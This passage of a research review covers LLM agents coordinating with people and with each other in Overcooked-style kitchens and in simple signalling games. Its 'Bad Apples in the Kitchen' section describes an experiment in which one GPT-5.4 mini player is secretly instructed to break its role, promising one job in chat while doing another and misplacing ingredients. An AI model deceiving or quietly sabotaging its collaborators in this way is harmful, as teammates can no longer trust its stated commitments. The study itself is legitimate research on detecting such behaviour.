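Such an experiment would need many more than 12 people. If the true effect were as large as HAPLAN's 16-point lead in Asymmetric Advantages, and individual scores varied as much as they did there, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 37 people per group, or 185 in all, by a standard calculation. If two causes each contributed 8 points, detecting either one would take about 150 people per group. Longer rounds could reduce these numbers. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* used four-minute games partly to make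 its results less random.

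## Language models that adapt during play

A plan written before a round may not fit what happens during play. Suppose the plan is for the person to fill the left pot and the AI to bring a plate and serve the soup. If the person is slow, the AI arrives with its plate while the pot still needs an onion. If the person drops a tomato into an onion soup, the soup may be worthless, but the AI's next task is still to serve it. The customers' orders may change halfway through the round, or the person may serve the soup first, leaving the AI with nothing to collect. HAPLAN lets people correct a plan, but only between rounds.

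A language model can instead choose each task during play, based on the current state of the kitchen. It then doesn't have to plan for everything in advance, but it does have to infer what its partner is doing and respond before the situation changes.

### ProAgent

Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *ProAgent*, built an early system of this kind, which later researchers often use for comparison. It repeats five steps:

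1. A program describes the kitchen in words, including what each cook is holding and what is in the pots.
2. The language model analyses the scene, predicts what the partner will do next and picks a task for its own cook, such as "pick up an onion".
3. The system checks whether the cook can do this task now. If not, the model has to explain what went wrong and choose again.
4. A controller turns the task into moves.
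5. The system records what the partner really did next to what the model had predicted, and includes both in a later prompt.

For example, the model might predict that its partner, Bob, will fetch a dish, and send its own cook for an onion. Bob then picks up an onion too. The next prompt includes both the wrong prediction and what Bob actually did, so the model can account for the mistake. Zhang and colleagues call this belief revision. The language model itself does not change, so it would lose these corrections in a new conversation without those records.

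ProAgent needed no training in the game. With other AI agents as partners, it did better than five methods based on self-play and population training. With models of human players as partners, it scored over 10% more on average than the best earlier method. These tests did not include live people, who would have had to wait for the model's answers.

### A slow model for language and a fast one for moves

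Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, address the slow responses of agents built on large language models, which they note can take from seconds to minutes. Players in their version of Overcooked act about three times a second, so a player who pauses for even two seconds misses about six actions. The game also has deadlines, food that burns, and orders that keep arriving, so nobody could write a complete plan beforehand.

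The Hierarchical Language Agent divides the work among three parts. The "Slow Mind", which uses GPT-3.5, interprets what the person says and writes replies. The "Fast Mind", which uses a compressed version of Llama 2, a smaller model, chooses among 21 tasks such as chopping lettuce or putting out a fire. The "Executor", a hand-written script, finds a path and makes the moves.

Suppose the person says "Chop 3 tomatoes" and later adds "One more". The second request is unclear without the first, so the Slow Mind reads the command history to work out what the person means. The Fast Mind starts from the person's own words and switches to the Slow Mind's interpretation as soon as it is ready. The Slow Mind also checks from time to time whether the cook has finished the job.

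A small model sometimes picks poor tasks, so Liu and colleagues combine its preferences with hand-written values. The agent chooses the available task a with the highest score:

log P(a) + α V(a)

P(a) is the probability that the Fast Mind gives to task a, V(a) is how much the task helps to earn points, and α is the weight on V(a). This weight is small while the person's command is unfinished and larger afterwards. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the Fast Mind gives chopping a probability of 0.6 and serving 0.2, a difference of about 1.1 in log probability, and that V(a) is 1 higher for serving. The cook then keeps chopping, as the person asked, if α is 0.5, but serves if α is 2.

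In tests with people, the full agent earned about 50% more points than the alternatives, and people preferred it. It also responded about ten times faster than the best competitor. The alternatives were versions of the same agent with one part missing, so the result shows that the parts work well together, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would compare with a trained partner or a written plan.

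The people in this study could speak to the AI or pause the game to type. That may be why communicating was less of a burden than in the burger-making game described earlier, where players had to click on messages while cooking.

Talk during play also helped in a slower game. In 2024, Shenghui Chen, Daniel Fried and Ufuk Topcu had people and an AI take turns moving one shared piece through a maze, where each player had some information the other lacked. The AI translated the person's messages into a small set of signals about intentions, used these in its search for a move, and turned its own signals into sentences. Pairs needed fewer turns when they could communicate. Because the players alternate, no one loses a move by sending a message.

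### Noticing a change and acting on it

An agent can correctly identify its partner's new job and still carry on with its own old one. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) call this the belief-action gap in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*. It arises because agents like ProAgent choose tasks that take many steps. If the partner changes jobs during such a task, the agent may finish the task before reconsidering.

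Their agent keeps a probability for each job the partner might be doing and updates it after each visible move:

new probability of a job ∝ old probability × probability of the observed moves, given that job

As an illustration, suppose the agent initially gives an 80% probability that its partner is chopping and 20% that it is plating. The partner then takes two steps towards the plates. Each step has a probability of 0.1 if the partner is chopping and 0.6 if it is plating. Chopping now has a weight of 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008 and plating 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072, so the probability of plating rises to 90%. The agent can't see its partner's real policy, so it uses its own movement controller to estimate how a cook doing each job would move.

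Before each update, the agent also checks how likely the latest moves were under its current best guess. If they were very unlikely, it may interrupt its own task and ask the language model for a new one. The check comes first because the update might lead the agent to favour a job that explains the moves, and they would no longer seem unlikely. To avoid reacting to every odd step, the agent interrupts only if its guess was steady and confident, it is in the middle of a task, and it has not just replanned.

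Goel and colleagues tested this with 12 trained programs as partners, each rewarded for particular jobs such as plating or washing, and no people or human models. In an open kitchen, the new agent and ProAgent identified the partner's job about equally often (79% and 78%). But even when they were right, ProAgent chose or continued an unsuitable task in 41% of cases, compared with 20% for the new agent. So better guesses about the partner can't explain the difference.

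Another test comes closest to comparing a fixed course of action with one that can be revised. Both versions in the table gave the language model the same information about its partner, but only one could interrupt a task. The table shows average scores.

| Kitchen | Jobs the partners preferred | With interruption | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Plating and washing | 1,533 | 1,190 |
| Open | Chopping and filling pots | 337 | 263 |
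| Open | Fetching mushrooms and rice | 1,420 | 1,110 |
| Ring | Plating and washing | 663 | 566 |
| Ring | Chopping and filling pots | 231 | 264 |
| Ring | Fetching mushrooms and rice | 506 | 439 |

Interruption helped in five of these six cases, but scores varied a lot. If the 20 runs behind each average were independent, only the two gaps of more than 300 points would be statistically significant on their own. In a third kitchen, where the cooks had to pass items to each other, both versions scored almost nothing. The version without interruption still chose a new task whenever it finished one, so it was not following a fixed plan.

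Replanning more often did not generally help. With the plating and washing partners in the open kitchen, the agent interrupted itself about twice per round and scored 1,533. A version that replanned whenever the partner finished a job or held a relevant item replanned 169 times and scored 1,510. The difference in score is negligible, but the extra requests would matter to a person waiting for the AI.

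With GPT-4o, Goel and colleagues' agent scored 337 to ProAgent's 388 in one open-kitchen case, although they write that it beat ProAgent everywhere. It won that case only with the newer GPT-5.2, by 395 to 392. In seven of the nine cases, at least one of two agents trained for the game outscored both versions. Switching to GPT-5.2 did not consistently improve the agent's scores.

### Moving the reasoning to before the game

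Another way to avoid the delay is to have the language model think in advance but write rules instead of a list of tasks. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this with two decision trees. One predicts what the partner will do next, and the other uses that prediction to choose the AI's task. The language model, GPT-4o, writes both trees and turns them into ordinary program code.

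The code then plays with a training partner. The language model reads a log of the game, looks for a branch that caused a problem and suggests a repair. The system keeps the new tree if it scores at least as well as the best one so far. It repeats this process ten times. During the real game, the system doesn't use the language model.

In the Cramped Room kitchen, for example, the AI using the first tree went for a plate whenever a soup was ready, even if another pot still needed onions. With the repaired branch, it went for a plate only when no pot needed filling. This and two other repairs raised the average score from 160 to 187.

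Such a tree is a plan with conditions, so it can handle a late partner or an unfinished soup if one of its branches covers the case. People could also read it before playing, as some participants in Paleja and colleagues' study did with the decision trees there.

Zhang and colleagues tested the trees with six kinds of AI partner, including a human model, and with 20 volunteers. They claim a 35.4% improvement, but that is relative to the average of all the alternatives, including weak ones. With AI partners, the trees scored about 8% more than ProAgent and 6% more than CausalPlan, another method that consults a language model during play. The time saving is more impressive, as the trees took 97.1% less time per decision than those two methods on average. The researchers left ProAgent out of the test with people because its delays were too long for a live game.

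With human partners, the full method scored highest on average in all five kitchens, ahead of a version whose second tree ignored the prediction about the partner. With AI partners, though, that simpler version outscored the full method in three of the five. Predicting a partner may be more useful when the partner behaves sensibly, and the AI partners' actions may have been harder to interpret.

The trees also learned their training partners' habits. In Forced Coordination, where cooks pass everything over a counter, a tree could learn when one partner tended to leave an onion or a plate there, and then do worse with a partner who had a different habit. Agents trained by self-play learn the same kind of convention, but in the trees it is written in readable code.

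### When both cooks adapt

Adapting can itself cause a clash. Suppose both cooks head for the onions, and both notice. If both then switch to the plates, they clash again. An agent that has practised only with partners who never change may not have learned to deal with this.

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent for such partners in three stages. The agent is a neural network trained on the game, not a language model. In the game's kitchen, a counter separates the two cooks, and each salad needs one ingredient from each side. The cooks have to agree on one of three recipes without talking, and they make five salads in a row together.

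The first stage uses hand-written cooks that each always make one recipe. In the second stage, a group of agents learns to work with those cooks. Because the cooks never switch, the agents learn to wait and see which recipe their partner is making, and they commit to a recipe after their partner in 85.5% of rounds. In the third stage, the final agent trains with these followers, whose policies no longer change. It learns to commit first, and does so in 79.6% of rounds with new partners of the same type.

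As in Ellingsen and Östling's model of talk, each level responds to the one below it. Keeping the lower levels fixed also prevents two agents from inventing a private code. Agents that trained jointly made the salad every time with the partners they had trained with, but only 18.75% of the time with partners from other training runs.

NestRL succeeded 82% of the time with adaptive programs it had not encountered before, compared with 63% for the same network trained only with the fixed cooks. Five competing designs also improved when Biswas and colleagues trained them in stages, one rising from 35% to 92%. The training scheme therefore seems to matter more than the network's design.

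They then had 25 people play with NestRL and with PACE, an agent designed to identify its partner's type. People completed 79.6% of salads with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. With NestRL, the success rate tended to rise over the five salads, and people found it more adaptive than PACE and felt less rushed. But the PACE agent in this test hadn't trained in stages, as NestRL had. When PACE did train that way, it matched NestRL in the tests with programs, so the human result doesn't show that NestRL's network is better.

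### NestRL against a current language model

Biswas and colleagues also ran ProAgent with GPT-6.1 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI. The language model chose from high-level skills such as "pick up an ingredient" or "chop", and a separate program found the path. Its partners were the same fixed and adaptive programs, not people.

| Partners | GPT-6.1 Sol | NestRL |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, can make every recipe | 89% | 82% |
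| Adaptive, can make only two of six recipes | 33% | 77% |

The language model succeeded every time with partners who never changed, and it beat NestRL when the partner could follow any choice it made. It did much worse when it first had to find out what the partner was able to make. Its success rate there rose from 16% with the first dish to 46% with the fifth, so it learned from experience, but slowly.

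NestRL had learned to test its partner by picking up one ingredient and holding it. A partner who could use that ingredient typically fetched a matching one after 12 steps, while a partner who couldn't took 29 steps to pick up something it could use. When the first choice was wrong, the agent switched in 61% of cases to something the partner could make. Only about a fifth of those rounds succeeded, but none succeeded without a switch.

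These figures depend on the high-level skills. When the researchers asked language models for single moves instead, the models often failed at jobs that one cook can do alone, though the researchers give no success rates. The failures fit the earlier results from *ParaCook*.

### When one cook abandons its role

The most detailed evidence on partners who drift from a plan comes from *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026), in which four copies of the language model GPT-5.4 mini played a version of Overcooked-AI together, without any people. Each had a role from the start. Player 1 brought onions, Player 2 brought tomatoes, Player 3 chopped, and Player 4 looked after the pots and served. They could chat while they worked.

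In three quarters of the 720 games, Player 2 had hidden instructions to break its role about 30% of the time. It did this by promising one job in the chat and doing another, taking over its teammates' jobs, or leaving half-finished ingredients on inconvenient counters. Nothing its teammates said could change its behaviour, so they had to work around it.

The table combines results from the three kitchens with the ordinary instructions. The last two columns give the share of games in which a teammate blamed Player 2, and the share in which a teammate blamed Player 2 and described the problem in the same message.

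| What Player 2 did | Soups served | When the team first noticed | Blamed Player 2 | Also described the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept to its role | 7.4 | | | |
| Promised one job and did another | 6.0 | Action 47 | 90% | 61% |
| Took over teammates' jobs | 6.3 | Action 42 | 88% | 54% |
| Left ingredients in bad places | 4.7 | Action 77 | 97% | 31% |

Leaving ingredients in bad places did the most damage, and was the only departure that lowered the score significantly in all three kitchens. A misplaced tomato causes trouble only later, when somebody else needs it, and by then the cause is hard to see. Teams often responded by repeatedly asking Player 2 for the tomato without adding any information. Taking over other jobs did the least damage overall, probably because the work was still useful.

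According to Heo and colleagues, teams recovered when one message not only identified Player 2 as the culprit but also described the problem in the kitchen, such as a pot that already had its tomatoes. The others could then reorganise. When Player 2 broke its promises, the speaker changed its own job to cover the gap in nearly half of the corrections.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. When the trouble was broken promises, games with such a message produced about 1.5 more soups than games in which somebody merely blamed Player 2, but the difference was only about half a soup for the other two types of trouble (these figures are calculated from the published averages). The message may not have caused the difference, since a problem that is easy to describe may also be easy to fix.

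### The cost of vigilance

Heo and colleagues also gave half the teams stronger instructions to identify who was causing a breakdown and speak to that player directly. These instructions raised output from 2.7 soups to 4.8 when Player 2 was leaving ingredients in bad places, and from 5.0 to 6.5 when Player 2 took over other jobs. They made no real difference when Player 2 broke promises.

But in teams where nobody was misbehaving, output fell 37.5%, from 8.0 soups to 5.0. Judging by the chat logs, players apparently treated ordinary delays as somebody's fault. Each complaint then interrupted both the player who wrote it and the one who had to respond, over problems that would have resolved without intervention.

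The loss is large, but its exact size is uncertain. The sound teams with ordinary instructions average 8.0 soups in this comparison but 7.4 in the earlier results, and the teams with misplaced ingredients average 2.7 and 4.7, respectively. Measured from 7.4, the drop to 5.0 would be about 32%.

Taken at face value, the figures from this comparison show that strict monitoring adds 2.1 soups when a teammate is misplacing ingredients and loses 3.0 when no one is. It would increase average output only if the chance of having such a teammate were above about 59%. Most teams would do better to look for a build-up of unused ingredients or a fall in output before blaming anyone.

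All the players were language models, so the figures can't be assumed to apply to people. A person might notice a misplaced tomato sooner, or react worse to an unfair accusation.

### Planning ahead compared with adapting

| Method | What a language model does during play | Partners in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| HAPLAN | Nothing | Scripts and 12 people |
| ProAgent, original tests | Chooses each task | Other programs and human models |
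| Hierarchical Language Agent | Interprets requests and chooses tasks | People |
| Bayesian partner modelling | Chooses tasks and replans after a surprise | 12 trained programs |
| Policy tree | Nothing | Six kinds of program, including a human model, and 20 people |
| NestRL | Nothing | Other programs and 25 people |
| Heo and colleagues' teams | Chooses tasks and chats for all four players | Other language models |

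Writing a plan before play takes no time from the game, though the person may have to wait for it. A model that thinks during play loses moves with every answer, and a more capable model can lose more. In Heo and colleagues' game, the full-sized GPT-5.4 served fewer soups than the mini version in sound teams (6.9 versus 7.4). From its logs, the larger model appears to have spent more of its limited turns on discussion.

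An AI is also easier for the person to predict when it sticks to a written plan. An AI that revises its choice may switch jobs just as the person moves to cover the gap. It can reduce this risk by announcing the change, as the Hierarchical Language Agent can, or by committing early and visibly, as NestRL usually does. A readable policy tree would let people look up the AI's responses in advance, but few people would want to memorise it.

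An agent that adapts during play copes better with a partner's mistakes. If an onion never arrives, ProAgent can choose another task, while an agent following a fixed list can't. But adapting also introduces errors that a fixed list rules out. The agent may mistake a detour for a change of job, or drop a good plan because of a short delay, much as the vigilant teams did. HAPLAN's plans can be wrong too, but the person has a chance to catch the error before the round starts.

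None of these studies compares a language model that writes a plan before play with one that adapts during play while keeping the partners and movement skills the same. Goel and colleagues' test with and without interruption is close, but both versions kept choosing new tasks. Guan and colleagues' comparison of HAPLAN with trained agents doesn't isolate the effect of planning ahead, because the two also differed in several other ways, described earlier.

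The two approaches can also be combined. Heo and colleagues' players started with fixed roles, but their instructions allowed them to cover for a teammate who had been idle for a long time while the work was stuck. A person and an AI could similarly follow the written plan until something clearly goes wrong. Whether that would beat either approach alone depends largely on how often things go wrong, so a fair test would need both rounds in which the partner follows the plan and rounds in which it doesn't.

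## Language models that cannot talk first, and general rules written for them

Two cooks who already expect the same things of each other don't need a plan. Language models might be such partners, because they learn from similar human writing and could have picked up the same habits. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether models from different companies can coordinate the first time they meet, without talking beforehand. The games had no human players and were small enough to show exactly where a pair goes wrong.

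The models played as either text agents or code agents. A text agent read the rules, its role and what had happened so far, then named its next action. A code agent read the rules once and wrote a program for both roles, and the researchers then paired its code for one role with a different program's code for the other. The researchers instructed both kinds of agent to aim for good scores with independently made partners.

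### The cat, the dog and the light bulb

Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, is asked to name it. In Gessler and colleagues' version of this game, the bulb that lit up identified the animal. Here there is only one bulb, and the rules give it no meaning. Alice can turn it on or leave it off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game. Unless she ends it, Bob can guess or decline.

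| Alice | Bob | Points for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the game | Has no turn | 1 |
| Removes the wall | Names the animal he sees | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Signals with the bulb | Guesses correctly | 10 |
| Signals with the bulb | Guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Signals with the bulb | Declines to guess | 0.5 |

If both players take "on" to mean cat and "off" to mean dog, or both use the opposite code, they earn 10 points every time. If they have no shared code and Bob tosses a coin, they average ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0, whereas removing the wall always earns 5.

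Suppose Alice expects Bob to guess and thinks he shares her code with probability q. Signalling is then worth 10q − 10(1 − q), or 20q − 10, which is more than 5 only if q is above 75%. If Bob has no idea what the light means, he should decline to guess, since 0.5 points is better than the average of 0 from guessing. Alice's signal then earns less than the 1 point she would have got by ending the game. Two strangers should therefore remove the wall.

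### Opposite codes, both "natural"

In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither code was better and that choosing one was risky, but chose "on means cat" on the grounds that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 called "on means dog" the natural convention, reasoning that a light is a kind of warning. It did not consider declining to guess, and the pair failed.

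Gemini 3 Pro used its code consistently, so it did well with a copy of itself. Other models did not have a consistent code. When Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same situation 100 times, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a large model from Alibaba, turned the light on for both animals when it played Alice. When it played Bob, it took "on" to mean cat and "off" to mean dog. Two copies playing together would therefore name every cat correctly and every dog wrongly, for an average score of zero.

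Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the game well. As Alice they nearly always removed the wall, and as Bob they declined to guess when they saw only a light.

The researchers then told each model that its partner was an identical copy. A model with a stable idea of the natural code could have used it safely and earned 10 points. GPT-5.2 had previously removed the wall in about 75% of cases, but now did so in only about 5%. In the rest, it turned on the light regardless of the animal. The models behaved as if they shared a natural code with their copies when they did not.

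Hayler and colleagues ran the game again with some newer models. The table gives the average over five games for each pairing.

| Alice | Grok 4.5 as Bob | Gemini 3.1 Pro as Bob | DeepSeek V3.2 as Bob | GPT-5.2 as Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 | 3 | 7 | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 |

Pairs of different models averaged about 2.9 points, well below the 5 points guaranteed for removing the wall. Five games are too few to rank the pairings, since one wrong guess changes an average by 4 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are still informative, because it scored exactly 5 with every partner, the same score as removing the wall.

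### The same game in other words

A game's best strategy depends on its payoffs, not its wording. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red light and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think did so less often. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B even more likely to end the game at once. Several other models kept sending the same uninformative signal in every version.

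The code agents often tried to derive a code from the order of the words. "Cat" comes before "dog", so some programs matched "cat" with "on", which they treated as the light's first state. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so they matched "cat" with "off". Even a strict alphabetical rule would fail if the two agents read the game in different languages, because in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

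Alphabetical order sometimes gives models a shared convention. In a game called Tiny Hanabi Fixed, each player holds card 1 or card 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees that choice before also choosing A, B or C. If both choose B, they always earn 8. To earn 10, the first player has to show which card they hold by playing A for one and C for the other, and either letter can stand for either card. Most programs matched A with 1 and C with 2, and programs written by different models averaged 9.5 points together. Methods such as Other-Play, which ignore labels, would earn only 8.

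The same habit causes trouble in the original Tiny Hanabi, where the payoffs make the opposite code the only one that always earns 10. Some programs used that code and others kept to alphabetical order, so pairs of programs from different models averaged only 6.5. Hayler and colleagues found a similar split in a lever game, where agents could choose the lever with the highest reward, 1.01 points, or one marked with a big red arrow. Programs written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro's reliably chose the higher reward. Both levers are focal points, so two players can each choose one and still fail to match.

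Models did much better when the message resembled ordinary conversation. In a card game called Hint-Guess, one player shows a card to tell the other which card to pick, and the best hint is usually the card that looks most like the target. Text agents scored about as well as human players had in an earlier study, and they reasoned in similar ways. One pair failed even though the hinter showed an exact copy of the target, because the guesser, GPT-5.4, had devised an elaborate code in which that card stood for a different one. The human and model scores come from separate games, so we can't tell from them how well a person and a model would play together.

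These results suggest that language models share some habits of communication but not a dependable set of arbitrary conventions. A person cannot know in advance which of these a new game will require.

### Failures in seven of nine games

Hayler and colleagues tested two text agents, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2, in nine games. They paired each model with a copy of itself, which should be easier than working with a different model. The table shows how often the researchers counted the score as a failure, such as zero or below in Cat and Dog.

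| Game | What the players have to settle | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | What the light means | 53% | 9% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | What a signal means, over ten rounds | 4% | 16% |
| The same with hidden signals | As above, but Alice can't see which signal her button sends | 8% | 14% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Which choice stands for which card | 23% | 10% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | As above, with two equally good codes | 21% | 20% |
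| Brittle Bridge | Who crosses first | 14% | 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Who goes through first | 0% | 2% |
| Matrix Game | Which of several equally good cells to choose | 34% | 22% |
| Permuted Levers | Which of five levers to pull, over ten rounds | 2% | 2% |

Both models failed noticeably often in seven of the nine games, at rates from 4% to 53%. In the other two, the players can watch each other and adjust from turn to turn.

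The bridge and the tunnel are the most like a kitchen, because they require the players to divide up roles. In the tunnel, two players start at opposite ends, and only one can pass the narrow point at a time. Text agents handled this well, but code agents often didn't. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the player heading right waits, while GPT-5.2's program gives that player priority. If Claude's program controls the player heading right and GPT-5.2's controls the player heading left, both wait.

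### A failure in Hanabi

The researchers also tried a small version of Hanabi with three colours, cards numbered 1 to 3, and one life instead of three. In one game, the yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT-5.2 held a second yellow 1, which was now useless, and a red 1, which it could play. It knew from an earlier hint that the first of these cards was a 1.

Gemini 3 Pro gave the hint "1", which pointed to both cards, to show that the newer card was also a 1 and ready to play. But GPT-5.2 followed the Good Touch Principle, a rule common among experienced human players, under which players assume that partners give hints only about cards that will eventually be played. It therefore treated both cards as useful and played the older one, which was the spare yellow 1, and the game ended with a score of zero.

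Both readings are sensible. GPT-5.2 knew a real human convention, but the pair failed because Gemini wasn't following it. A newcomer to hanab.live has the same problem. Hayler and colleagues found that most of the models' failures in this game came from mismatched assumptions like this.

### Newer models and more reasoning

To check whether newer, more capable models notice that they have no shared code, Hayler and colleagues counted how often these models removed the wall when playing Alice. More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5, which removed it in 0%, 13% and 74% of cases at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and Grok 4.5, which did so in 26%, 46% and 49%. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in only 6%, 6% and 11% of cases, far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

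Extra reasoning seemed to hurt smaller models. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 at low effort to 0.9 at high effort, and its reasoning more often included an invented shared convention and the assumption that the partner would follow it. Grok 4.1 Fast showed a similar but weaker pattern, with scores of 1.2, −0.8 and 0.4, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

A person choosing an AI partner therefore can't rely on a newer model or more reasoning time. Success depends on the model recognising that its partner may have reached a different conclusion by equally good reasoning, and some models instead use the extra time to build a more convincing case for their own code.

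### A rule for every game

As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose a coordination-friendly definition, a short text of general principles that all developers would give to their agents, whatever game the agents will play. The idea comes from work on Other-Play, but here the designers agree on a text instead of a training method.

The researchers' own version tells an agent to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention, and gives two tests:

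- Could a different signalling code have done the same job?
- If the players are in the same position, could they swap roles?

A "yes" to either question counts against the action. According to the text, most actions rely on some convention, so the agent must judge whether the convention is arbitrary or essential. In Cat and Dog, "on means cat" fails the first test because "on means dog" would work just as well. Removing the wall passes because Bob can then see the animal himself.

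Adding this text to the prompt made every pairing in the cross-play table above score exactly 5. The researchers also tried showing the models worked examples of good coordination from three other games, but some pairs still failed. The perfect scores are striking, but Cat and Dog is an easy test for the rule because the rule's first question nearly gives away the answer.

### Searching for a better rule

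Hayler and colleagues also had language models search for a rule automatically, using Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge as practice games:

1. GPT-5.4 proposes several one-sentence rules, and the search starts with five of them.
2. Grok 4.1 Fast writes 15 programs for each game without seeing any rule.
3. A second language-model step, the critic, compares each program with a rule and rewrites the program if it breaks the rule, up to four times.
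4. Every revised program plays with every other, and their average score becomes the rule's score.
5. GPT-5.4 changes one of the best rules, for example by adding, removing or rewording a sentence. The new rule has to beat the old one in one game before the researchers' program tests it in both.
6. The program drops a rule if another does at least as well in both games and better in one.

After 20 rounds of changes, the program puts the two games' scores on the same scale and picks the surviving rule with the best average. The chosen rule is about two-thirds shorter than the researchers' own text. Under this rule, agents should prefer actions that make sense for several ways a partner might understand the situation, and avoid actions that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason.

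With this version, an agent considers what happens if its partner reads the situation differently, so it doesn't have to decide whether a convention is arbitrary or essential, as it does with the researchers' version.

### What the rules gained and what they cost

Text agents benefited most. With the researchers' rule, Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six of the nine games and GPT-5.2 in five. The rule found by the search helped Grok 4.1 Fast even more as a text agent, although the search had used only programs. Neither rule improved the models' scores in the small Hanabi game.

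The rule sometimes reduced failures but also lowered scores. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, the players repeat a version of Cat and Dog for ten rounds, so they can learn a code as they go. Without the rule, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both models stopped failing, but they spent points to reveal the answer in every round and scored exactly 50.

In Brittle Bridge, the opposite happened. The bridge collapses if both players stay on it for more than one turn, and a collapse carries a 1,000-point penalty. With the rule, Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate rose from 14% to 30% because each player sometimes waited for the other to go first. But its average score improved from about −150 to −16, since waiting loses far fewer points than a collapse.

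For code agents, the gains were smaller. The table gives average scores without and then with the researchers' rule.

| Game | Both halves of one program | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.8 → 5.5 | 2.4 → 4.6 | −0.5 → 4.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.5 → 9.2 | 7.4 → 7.7 | 6.5 → 6.6 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 9.9 → 8.8 | 9.5 → 7.5 | 9.5 → 7.1 |
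| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 96 → 63 | 76 → 40 | 25 → 36 |

The first column shows that before the rule, nearly every program played Cat and Dog perfectly when it played both roles, but programs by different models did worse together, on average, than random guessing. Such programs are therefore easy to overrate if they are tested only with themselves.

The rule clearly helped code agents only in Cat and Dog and in the lever game with the red arrow. It hurt them in Tiny Hanabi Fixed because it discouraged the alphabetical code that the programs already shared. Their average there fell to 7.1, below the 8 points they would have earned by always choosing B. The rule from the automatic search helped modestly when programs written by different models played together, but not when the same model had written both.

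Hayler and colleagues think that being too cautious is better than relying on brittle conventions that can fail badly. Whether they are right depends on the game. Caution makes sense at the bridge, where a clash loses 1,000 points, but much less sense over ten rounds in which an early mistake loses few points and helps the players learn a code.

Ad-Hoc Conventions also allows a better compromise. Alice can signal in the first round with any code she likes, while Bob declines to guess and takes 0.5 points. Bob then learns the right answer and can infer what the signal meant. If Alice keeps to her code, Bob can rely on precedent, in Lewis's sense, instead of guessing, and the pair earns 10 points in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 90.5.

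### A general rule or a plan for one kitchen

HAPLAN's written plans and coordination-friendly definitions both shape what an agent does before it meets a partner, but only the plans can assign specific jobs. A plan for Many Orders, for example, can give the left pot to the person and the middle pot to the AI. A coordination-friendly definition names no pots, jobs or players, and only gives an agent a way to choose when nobody has assigned the jobs.

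The two players must share a plan, and they need a new one for each new kitchen. Developers would have to agree on a general rule only once, before they know which games their agents will play. Choosing the rule is also a coordination problem, since several wordings might work if everyone used them, but developers can talk to each other even when their agents can't.

A general rule can also help when only one side has it. If only Alice has the rule, she removes the wall, and the pair earns 5 points as long as Bob names the animal he sees. If only Bob has it, he declines to guess and the pair gets 0.5 points, which is better than −10. A plan that only one cook has read offers less protection, because the other cook may take the same job.

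But the safe option does not give the best outcome. If Alice and Bob could agree beforehand that "on" means cat, they would earn 10 points instead of 5. The code would still be arbitrary, but they would no longer have to guess. Written plans have the same advantage in a kitchen.

Hayler and colleagues did not test their rule in Overcooked-AI, but they suggest doing so in future work. In Counter Circuit, the rule would probably favour carrying onions all the way round, because passing them across the counter depends on the partner. The mirror-image kitchens of Soup Coordination would be harder, because either cook could fill the shared pot, so every division of labour fails the test about swapping roles. A cautious cook might wait for the other to start, as the players did at the bridge.

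### One word before acting

Language models also do much better when they can send even a very short message. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four models play a stag hunt for three rounds. If all four hunted the stag, each got 10 points. If any model hunted a hare, the stag hunters got nothing. A hare was worth 3 points whatever the others did.

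Hunting the stag is worth the risk only if the chance that all three other players will join is above 30%. If each decides independently, a player has to be about 67% sure that each one will join, because 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 is about 0.3.

In groups of four different models, no model chose the stag without messages, but 96.7% of choices were for the stag when each model could first send one word to the whole group. In groups of two pairs of related models, messages raised the share from 52.2% to 100%. In successful rounds, 73% of the messages were "stag". Other words, such as "together", worked less well, probably because they didn't name an action.

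As in Cooper and colleagues' stag hunt, the players had no reason to mislead each other. One outcome was plainly the best, so the models didn't have to choose between equally good plans. They only needed the messages to reassure them that the others would take the risk.

This was a pilot study with older open models, including Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested GPT-4o and o1-preview, but in a different game where players contribute tokens to a shared pot and can pay to punish each other.

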